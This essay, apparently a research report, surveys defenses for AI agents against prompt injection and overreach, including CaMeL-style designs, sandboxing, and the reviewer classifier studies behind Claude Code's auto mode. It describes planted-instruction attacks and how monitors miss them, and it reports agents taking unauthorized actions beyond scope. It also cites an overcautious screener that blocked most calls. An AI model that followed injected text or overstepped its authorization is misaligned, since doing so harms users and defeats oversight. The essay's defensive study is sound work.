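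Suppose a detector catches 95% of hijacked runs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If half of all runs are hijacked, 95% of its alarms are real. If one run in 1,000 is hijacked, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for each real one, and the people reviewing the alarms may stop paying attention.

New tools make this harder. One of the detectors tested in *What Standard Evaluations Hide* counts how often an agent calls each tool that appeared in the training data. If a run uses only tools absent from that data, every count is zero, so the detector cannot distinguish good runs of this kind from bad ones.

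A model upgrade can also make a baseline out of date immediately. The first time Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent to write a fix, the behavior was new and useful, but a detector trained on the older model might well have flagged it. Clinton says an agent that drifts from its user's intent is indistinguishable from an insider attack, and cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organizations take 67 days on average to contain an insider incident.

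### Asking the agent what it intends

The engine could also require the agent to state a purpose with each request. Hardy describes a similar approach that Tymshare tried before it adopted capabilities, in which a new command let the compiler state whose authority it was using. Tymshare could trust that statement because its own programmers had written the code that made it. However, some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

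An agent's statement comes from the same model that might be mistaken or under an attacker's influence. In the DelegateGuard tests, agents declared which types of data they were sending, so a hijacked agent could leave the sensitive type off the list. An attacker gained nothing by claiming a different purpose, because DelegateGuard still limited the data and destinations. The protection came from limits that someone other than the agent had set in advance, and allowing a single unnecessary outside address in those limits let 30 of 45 attacks succeed.

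Stated intent still gives investigators a record, and it can expose a crude mismatch, such as an agent that says it is fixing checkout while it copies the customer database. An honest mistake is harder to expose, because the shop's agent would sincerely give the same purpose, "restore checkout", on both Monday and Thursday.

### A language model as the policy engine

If the policy engine lacks judgment, it could use a language model too. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built a version of NIST's policy decision point this way in *Agentic-ZTA*. A central agent receives each access request and consults specialist agents, which all run on the same Llama 3.1 model but have different instructions and policy documents. The identity, certificate and threat agents can each refuse a request outright. If none does, other agents assess factors such as device health, data policy and activity logs.

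Each agent returns a trust score s and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1. The central agent computes the average score weighted by confidence, T = Σcs / Σc, and compares it with a threshold that depends on how sensitive the resource is. Suppose one agent returns a score of 1.0 with confidence 0.9, and another returns 0.5 with confidence 0.6. Then T is (0.9 + 0.3) / 1.5, or 0.8. This is below the 0.85 that Roy and colleagues required for a classified network, so the system would refuse access.

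The system was tested on 160 invented requests in a simulated military network, half of which it should have allowed. It made the right decision 95% of the time, wrongly allowing three requests and wrongly refusing five. An ordinary program with the same policies written as if-then rules got all 160 right. The program took less than a millisecond per request, while the language models took between 46 and 134 seconds in the timed examples. The test computer had no graphics processor, so faster hardware would probably make the models much faster.

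This comparison favors the rules, because the correct answers followed from conditions someone had already written down, such as an expired security update or a failed login check. Roy and colleagues argue that language models could handle new threats and adapt faster when policies change. That may be true, but a fair test would need requests that the written rules don't settle, such as the shop's two restarts.

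A model that judges requests can also be too cautious. Ray used a small language model to screen an agent's tool calls, and successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. But the small model blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

A more capable model in the shop's policy engine might find the 300 unsaved orders in Thursday's logs and block the restart. But those logs could also contain an attacker's instructions, and Roy and colleagues did not test their system against prompt injection.

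## Can judgment be separated from the power to act?

A company can use hard limits to avoid relying on a model's decision, whether that model is the agent or its policy engine. The company leaves the model's reasoning unrestricted and sets up the system around it so that nothing the model writes can cause serious harm.

The best argument for this approach is that it works regardless of why the agent misbehaves. Anthropic points out that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never held them, whether the threat comes from a careless user, an attacker or a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal. This protection holds however many times an attacker tries, while training and filters only make bad behavior less likely. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, but 5% to 6%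 of the time when they could adapt and try 100 times.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when an attacker could keep rewriting planted instructions. Five defenses had nearly stopped a fixed set of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but four of them did worse against the rewritten ones. The exception was Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls and so doesn't need to recognize an attack.

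### Taking away the means

The simplest hard limit is to remove a function from the agent's tools, as Clinton advises for database deletion. In Claude Cowork, administrators can switch off individual actions within a connected service. Another setting lets an agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them, although the agent can presumably still ruin a file by overwriting it.

A second measure keeps credentials out of the agent's reach. When Cowork runs remotely, the agent works in a temporary sandbox that holds no passwords or tokens for the services it uses. The agent sends each request to a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds the credential and forwards the request to the service. A hijacked agent can't copy the credential for later use, but it can still misuse the service through the proxy.

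The sandbox's outgoing traffic also has to pass through a proxy that connects only to approved addresses and that the agent can't reconfigure. Clinton calls this the strongest control against prompt injection, because an attacker who has taken over the agent still has to get the data out. But data can leak through an approved address, as Cowork's leak through Anthropic's own service showed.

Tight boundaries can give an agent more freedom inside them. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, write only in its working folder, and use the network only with permission. After Anthropic introduced it, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. By July 2026 an internal agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. Clinton says the company can run the agent safely mainly because it works on temporary machines with no access to production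 keys, and a person reviews the code before anyone uses it.

OpenAI describes how this should work when an attack partly succeeds. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but can't merge it. The agent might still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach production.

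### Impossible or only tedious

Anthropic's zero trust guide, quoted in the newsletter post *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, offers a test for choosing controls: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) explains the reasoning. Many older defenses, such as limits on request rates or extra machines to pass through, work by wearing attackers down, but an AI attacker can work through tedious steps without getting bored. Anthropic therefore prefers credentials tied to specific hardware, tokens that expire, and networks with no path between two systems.

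The test is useful for agents too. Suppose the online shop lets its operations agent raise the database connection limit by 20% a night. An attacker who can plant text in the logs every night could more than double the limit in four nights, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. A fixed ceiling of 150 connections would prevent this no matter how many nights the attacker kept trying.

Controls that only make an attack tedious still have some value. They use up attackers' time and computing power, and each extra step gives someone another chance to notice the attack. Even an "impossible" attack is impossible only through the routes defenders have closed, and a general command line or a flaw in the sandbox may leave another open.

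### Patterns for untrusted text

Removing a dangerous function altogether works badly when the agent sometimes needs it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower restriction. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six patterns for more limited agents.

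| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't see the results of its actions, and picks only from a fixed list | Little through outside data, because the model never reads any |
| Plan then execute | Outside text can't change the list of tool calls | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document can't use tools or affect how other models read theirs | Get that document misclassified |
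| Dual LLM | The model that uses tools can't read untrusted text, and the model that reads it can't use tools | Corrupt a value that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | Outside text can't change the program that the model wrote beforehand | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The user's prompt can't shape the final reply, because the system removes it first | Influence the steps before its removal |

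The map-reduce pattern shows how restricting a model's output can limit the harm from hidden instructions. Suppose a user wants to find this month's invoices among hundreds of files and send them to the accountants. A separate model reads each file and may return only "yes" or "no". Hidden instructions in a file can get that file onto the list of invoices, but they can't get another file sent to a stranger.

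Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a related restriction to a whole session. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to be able to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the rule forbids the agent from working autonomously and requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

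An email agent that reads all incoming mail, searches a private inbox and sends replies has all three properties. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have it send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

The shop's operations agent has all three as well, so under Meta's rule someone would have to supervise it at 2 a.m., which would remove much of the reason for having it. A company could avoid this by treating its logs as trusted. Clinton's team did so for Anthropic's incident-response agent, reasoning that only an insider or someone with a stolen account could plant text there. A shop can't assume this if its logs record what strangers type into its website. Meta acknowledges that background work, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, will be hard to fit into the rule.

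### How CaMeL handles a simple request

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a leading example of the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on CaMeL, describes it as combining the dual-LLM pattern with a much older technique for tracking how information flows through a program.

Suppose a manager at the shop asks an agent to email the file roof-quote.pdf to Dana Ortiz. A planning model receives the manager's request, but not the contents of any file or message. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, along these lines:

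```
file = drive.read("roof-quote.pdf")
address = contacts.find("Dana Ortiz")
email.send(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its source, so the PDF is marked as coming from an outside roofing company and Dana's address as coming from the shop's own directory.

Some requests require a model to understand untrusted text. If the manager also wants the total price in the email, the program calls a second model, which reads the PDF but has no tools. This *quarantined* model returns the price, and the interpreter tags it as coming from the PDF and never passes it to the planning model.

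Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The shop's policy might allow an email with an attachment only if the recipient's address came from the manager or the directory, a condition the email to Dana meets.

Suppose the PDF contains hidden instructions for AI agents to send the customer list to a stranger. The planning model never reads those instructions, the quarantined model can't send anything, and no line of the program opens the customer list. But the attacker can still falsify the price in the email.

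The tags matter if the manager asks the agent to send the quote to "the address in the meeting notes". An attacker who edits the notes could try to redirect the file without changing the program's steps, but the interpreter would block the call because the address came from an untrusted document. This is similar to Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, with ordinary software tracking authority so that the model doesn't have to.

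### The cost in finished tasks

In early tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent's developers also used, CaMeL allowed almost no successful attacks and still completed many tasks, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of completed tasks "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

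A later test was less favorable to CaMeL. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own system, Randori. The table shows their results with MiMo-v2.5, the only model they tested in all four setups. They ran each task three times, and CaMeL's attack counts include only the runs that finished.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
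|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 65% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | 54% | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL's policies stopped every attack but roughly halved the number of completed tasks, because many banking tasks require the agent to act on something it has read. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

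Two features help Randori complete more tasks. The planning model first tests its program in a simulated bank that contains no text from outsiders, so it can safely fix errors before running the program on real data. The program can also *endorse* an untrusted value, declaring in advance that the value may be used for a sensitive purpose, such as the amount of a payment. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

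In both of those attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Endorsement let the attacker's payment through. Turning endorsement off blocks the attack but also prevents the agent from doing what the user asked.

Other 2026 designs show a similar tradeoff. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, which checks an agent's program against security rules written in Haskell, resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. TypeGuard completed 8 of 21 tasks with its policies on and 15 with them off. CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. Another system, TACIT, resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks.

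These near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that a program written for the user's task would never include. Writing the plan before reading anything generally defeats those attacks, even without tracking values.

### What the guarantee means

The property that these systems aim for is called *noninterference*. Let U be the untrusted text that an agent reads, and let A be the protected parts of what it does, such as which tools it calls and who receives an email. Language models are partly random, so the definition compares probabilities. For any two texts u and u′,

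P(A | U = u) = P(A | U = u′).

The condition is that an attacker who rewrites the text can't make any protected action more or less likely. The request to send Dana the quote can meet it, since she should get the email whatever the PDF contains.

Software has to track values carefully to guarantee this. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including one that could reveal private data. A program might change a variable only when a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it, so the variable stays public when the balance is high. A later line could then use it to send an email that reveals that the balance is high.

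Garby and colleagues use an interpreter with machine-checked proofs to avoid such gaps. Their version of the guarantee does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes, and it weakens when a program endorses untrusted data.

### A message that determines the plan

The manager next asks the agent to "read the roofing contractor's message and do whatever it sensibly requires." The contractor writes that rain has delayed the work, so Tuesday's delivery of tiles should move to Friday. The contractor also asks for the warehouse floor plan, gives new bank details for the final invoice, and mentions that a skylight has come loose and nobody should walk under it tonight.

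A sensible assistant would move the delivery, send the floor plan, and warn the night shift right away. It would also phone the contractor on a known number before changing the bank details, since fraudsters often send such requests. But CaMeL's planning model has to write the program before either model has read the message. The planning model could arrange a warning about the skylight, but only the quarantined model reads the message, and it can't warn anyone. Judgment here means connecting what the message says to what the shop should do, and the design deliberately separates the two.

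The definition of noninterference leads to the same conclusion. The agent should warn the night shift if the message mentions a loose skylight, and not otherwise, so P(A | U = u) must differ from P(A | U = u′) for the agent to be useful. No improvement in the planning model can remove this conflict with noninterference, because the manager has asked for actions that depend on an outsider's words.

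A planning model may write code that gets around the restriction. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies turned off, the planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file specified. This gave the file's author much the same control as an ordinary prompt injection would, and two attacks succeeded this way.

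One safer way to let the message have some influence is for the planning model to write several branches in advance, such as "if the contractor reports a delay, move the delivery to the next free day". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) takes this approach for agents that operate a computer screen, with all the loops and branches written before the agent looks at the screen. If a program has eight possible branches, an outsider can use a message to choose among eight outcomes, which is three bits of influence (log₂ 8). That may be quite safe if all eight are harmless. But the program can handle a case like the skylight only if somebody thought of it beforehand and included a branch for it.

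The planner can also revise the plan along the way. *Kaer* (2026) lets a planner respond to failures but isolates the untrusted report of what went wrong. One way to isolate the report is to reduce it to one of a small set of values, so the planner might learn "date unavailable" without reading the contractor's explanation. This works for familiar problems, but the loose skylight would probably be classified as "other", and the planner wouldn't learn what was wrong.

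*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents doing open-ended work have to revise both their plans and their permissions. An agent debugging software, for instance, can't know in advance which files it will need. The paper accepts that these revisions let untrusted text influence the plan, and that some security decisions will need a language model. It proposes showing that model only short, structured information and asking it a narrow question, such as whether a proposed change to the plan is malicious. People would decide ambiguous cases.

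Benchmarks can understate how much these designs lose on open-ended work. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore built AgentDyn, with 60 tasks that all require this. Some of the third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, such as a shopping site's request to log in first. Designs that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer tasks there. Progent also lost much of its usefulness, because accurate permissions are harder to write when an agent has more tools.

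The same tasks are attractive to attackers. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much the user left open and found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and deferred to whatever the content said. They add that people typically leave at least some details to the agent.

### The choice that remains

There is good evidence that designs like these can guarantee that outsiders don't steer certain actions, but this guarantee doesn't cover whether the agent's actions will be good.

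Suppose the shop's drive holds a draft quote and a final one, and the manager asks the agent to send Dana "the roof quote", meaning the final one. The planning model picks the draft. No attacker is involved, Dana's address comes from the directory, and she is allowed to read both files, so the tags give the interpreter no reason to block the message, and it sends her the draft.

Similarly, CaMeL could confirm that no outsider influenced a decision to raise the checkout database's connection limit, but the database might still go down. Meta warns that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

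When the planning model can endorse untrusted data, its judgment also affects the protection. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't rule out a careless planner endorsing too much, although the surrounding software can restrict what it endorses. A planner that lets the contractor's message supply bank details for a payment is making a security decision that may be wrong.

Hard limits still cap the damage when the model chooses badly, and if every action left to the agent is harmless, its choice matters much less. An agent that can only draft emails needs little judgment to be safe. But any of the four responses to the slow checkout could do harm in some circumstances, even waking the engineer. If the shop took away the three repairs, the agent could only wake the engineer, which a cheaper alarm could also do.

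## Can a human or a second model judge the actions?

Neither a rule nor a hard limit can settle whether the shop's agent should restart checkout on a particular night. Systems often send such decisions to a reviewer, either a person or another model. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its user by default before running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

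Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when people reviewed the agent themselves, they approved 97% of its permission prompts and rejected 39% of its plans.

Careful reviewers would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most commands are probably harmless, but suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, and many have set up broad rules that skip the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides some outside evidence for this. It examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (a few reports involved both).

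People may push back on plans more often because a plan is about their own goals, while judging a command takes technical knowledge of what it will do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar split in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, where users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

This suggests that human review is more useful for plans than for single commands. But someone who rejects a plan may just prefer a different approach, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of how well people spot danger. People also review a plan before the agent runs into surprises, so a manager who approves "find out why checkout froze and fix it" hasn't yet considered whether to erase 300 paid orders.

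### One dangerous command in a long session

To measure how well people spot danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

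The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
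| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone would have stopped, and 110 dangerous commands would still have run.

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If human and model mistakes were unrelated, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%). The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so a company can't assume that one reviewer will catch what the other misses.

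The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even early on the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

Anthropic commissioned this test of its own product and published it to justify changing the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than someone working on a live database. A reviewer that refused every command would also have scored 100%, and the announcement omits how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused.

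In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and points out that the classifier still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

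### What a person needs to see

The testers may have done poorly partly because a prompt shows so little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file to see anything wrong with the request.

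Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
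| The same facts, organized around what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the further gain from organizing them could be due to chance. More information also takes longer to read. Someone who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them with the best display, up from 27 with the short description, and would still approve almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

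Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differed, but the volunteers also saw a higher proportion of harmful requests. A reviewer who has just seen several bad requests has more reason to read the next one closely than someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, as they presumably are in most real work.

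A system can have a model pass only suspicious actions to a person, so that more of the actions the person reviews are ones that overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The model let eight actions through and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. People approved 46% of those seven. A group that reviewed every action without the model's help approved slightly fewer of them, 40%.

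Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Excluding the phone call, the group with the model still approved 40% of the overreaching actions, which included buying a lounge pass and reading private messages. The model had correctly identified the overreaching actions, but that did little good when the person was willing to allow them.

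Yan also let a third group write standing rules before the day began. For each kind of action, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most of the decisions later, and they blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

### Stepping in when it matters

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approving each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action.

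Human interruption works when someone is watching and the harm is slow or reversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public service are irreversible, but that is still 8,000 in every million. Nobody would be awake at 2 a.m. to interrupt the restart that erases the shop's 300 orders.

Some people therefore review only the riskiest actions by hand. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about selected customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but verifies each tool call when the agent changes production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

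The experiment with 1,053 testers tested something different, so it doesn't undermine that advice. A person who decides to examine three commands because each could bring down a database is likely to pay more attention than someone who has already answered fifty routine prompts. How much more they would catch is unknown.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier model that reviews an agent's actions. Routine actions, such as searching files, run without review. For the actions it reviews, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, because an attacker's planted instructions would usually be there.

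The classifier's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, including destroying data, weakening security, sending information to a service the user never specified, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. The classifier checks each action against this list, allows for narrow exceptions, and then looks for evidence that the user agreed to it. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate versions of the code) doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

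A fast first stage gives only a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. On its own, it would block 8.5% of harmless actions. When it flags an action, the model therefore reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. This second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets more harmful actions through.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system turns to a person.

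By default, the classifier treats only the agent's working folder and the code repositories linked to it as trusted, so Anthropic has companies list any other systems that belong to them.

Like fixed rules, this classifier would have trouble distinguishing the shop's two restarts. The number of unsaved orders would be in an earlier tool result, and Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input. The classifier could therefore tell Monday's restart from Thursday's only if the agent's earlier commands happened to contain a clue.

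Cursor, which makes another programming agent, instead lets its reviewing model read files before deciding, because whether a command that runs a script is safe depends on what the script contains. This gives the model more evidence, but also exposes it to any text an attacker has planted in those files.

### What the error rates imply

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate test, it missed 17% of 52 real *overeager actions*, which are harmful or unauthorized steps that an agent takes on its own initiative to finish a task.

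That is nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 were cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so they leave out any overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those might be harder for a classifier to catch too.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the measured rates apply.

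| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful actions | 83 | 17 |
| 99,900 harmless actions | about 400 | about 99,500 |

Only about one in six blocked actions is harmful (83 of 483). This is more tolerable than in a system that alerts an engineer each time, because a wrongly blocked agent can usually try something else. The 17 missed harmful actions are a bigger problem. If the true miss rate is between 9% and 30%, then 9 to 30 of the 100 harmful actions go ahead, each with all the access the agent's permissions allow.

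A person could review the 483 blocked actions, which would be much easier than looking for 100 harmful actions among 100,000. But that would mainly rescue good work that the classifier had stopped. The 17 harmful actions that the classifier approved would never reach the reviewer.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. It said that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably a step backward for anyone who had been reviewing each action carefully.

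Later versions of the classifier seem to work better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so neither figure predicts how often the classifier misses harmful actions in ordinary use.

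In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against the three Claude models run in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without it.

### Requests that leave the target open

Outside researchers got a much worse result when they tested auto mode on vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark built around four ordinary tasks: deleting old branches of code, canceling computing jobs, restarting faulty services and clearing stored files. The user's general aim is clear and nobody attacks the agent, but the request may leave doubt about exactly which items the agent should touch.

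Each task has 32 versions, making 128 prompts in total. Some name the exact item, while others only hint that something could use attention. The prompts also vary in how many items they might cover and in whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one. Fixed rules use details such as the owner and the ticket number to determine which items the user has authorized. An agent asked to cancel one person's old jobs might find a colleague's job with almost the same name.

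The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, or 81%, with a margin of error from about 74% to 87%. Another Claude model judged whether each action was authorized, using the fixed rules. A person checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 44.

Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which an agent had overstepped and someone had noticed. AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden items side by side. Its 81% also covers auto mode as a whole, including actions that the classifier doesn't review. The study used simulated systems and ran in April 2026, before Anthropic's later improvements.

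Which figure is more useful to a company depends on how its people give instructions. If the 100 harmful actions in the earlier example were all like those in AmPermBench, auto mode would stop about 19 of them instead of 83. The number for real work is probably between the two. But people give agents vague requests because they don't want to specify every item, so an agent's judgment is harder to review under the same conditions that make it useful.

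### Trusting the reviewer

A second model can still reduce risk a great deal, but only if it catches the mistakes made by the agent it reviews. According to Anthropic's description of auto mode, the classifier runs on Sonnet 4.6, the same model that Ji and colleagues used as the agent. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier, but two copies of a model might still misread a vague request in the same way. AmPermBench wasn't designed to measure how often that happens. A company could use a reviewer from another developer, though the testers' results suggest that even people and models tend to miss some of the same things.

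In the system NIST describes, people can read the policy engine's rules and work out how it will treat a request. They can't do that with a language model that judges an agent's actions, but they can test it on thousands of recorded actions. Its job is also narrower than the agent's, since it only has to allow or block each action. Its judgment is therefore easier to measure than the agent's, which gives a company a reasonable basis for some trust in it.

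But the recorded actions can't include every situation the reviewer will face, and the company needs a reviewer mainly for cases its rules didn't anticipate. In those cases, the company has to trust the second model's judgment about what the user wanted.

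## How are companies restricting their agents?

Large companies seem to give agents a lot of access they don't need, which leaves reviewers with more to catch. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege. So at least 61% were confident without provisioning least privilege (94 + 67.3 − 100).

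Some of that confidence probably comes from the wording of the question. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* asked security chiefs more specific questions, and fewer than half were confident that they could control what their agents interact with (46%) or authorize individual tool calls (45%).

The central idea of zero trust is to check an agent's authorization when it tries to act, but only 34.2% of EMA's respondents did this. TechInformed reports that another 38% relied on periodic policy reviews and 21% on standing permissions. Although NIST tells organizations to start with an automated, central inventory of their agents, 47% of respondents had none. Forgotten agents can also keep their access. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* warns that many abandoned pilot projects left working credentials behind.

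At 65% of the companies, an agent had acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access". This had a measurable impact at 29% of the companies, and the other 36% caught the problem before it did real harm. EMA didn't break the impacts down by type or severity.

The 65% is a share of companies, so it is a poor measure of how often a given agent misbehaves. If each agent independently had a 2% chance of overstepping in a year, a company with 10 agents would have an 18% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 50 would have a 64% chance. EMA surveyed only organizations with at least 1,000 employees, and many of them run dozens of agents.

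### Deciding what an agent may do

Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated segments, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% now let AI make some decisions and take some actions that needed a person's approval a year earlier. Most (84%) said they could see how AI accesses their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

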